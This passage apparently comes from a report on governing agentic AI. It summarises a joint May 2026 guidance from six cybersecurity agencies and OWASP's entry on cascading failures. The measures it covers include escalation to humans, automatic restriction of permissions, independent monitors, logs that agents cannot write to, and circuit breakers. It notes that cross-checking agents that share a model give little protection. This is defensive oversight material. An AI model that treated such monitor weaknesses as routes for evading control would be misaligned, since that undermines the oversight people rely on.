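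The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives more detailed advice, which is voluntary. Six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it jointly and published it in May 2026. It recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that systems automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also calls for rollback, phased deployment and chaos testing (deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds).

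On separation, the guidance recommends using several independent monitoring systems, checking critical facts against multiple sources, and logging what information an agent retrieves. Agents should have no write access to those logs. It also suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but this would give little protection if the agents shared a model or a data source. The guidance sets no thresholds or recall times. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent suspend someone's benefits.

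OWASP's entry on cascading failures is also voluntary. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a vendor's guide to the entry, lists isolation boundaries, credentials that an agent receives only when a task needs them, and tamper-evident logs. It also recommends a circuit breaker between the agent that plans an action and the one that carries it out. PointGuard AI sells such breakers, but the placement makes sense because a breaker there stops a bad plan before it has any outside effect.
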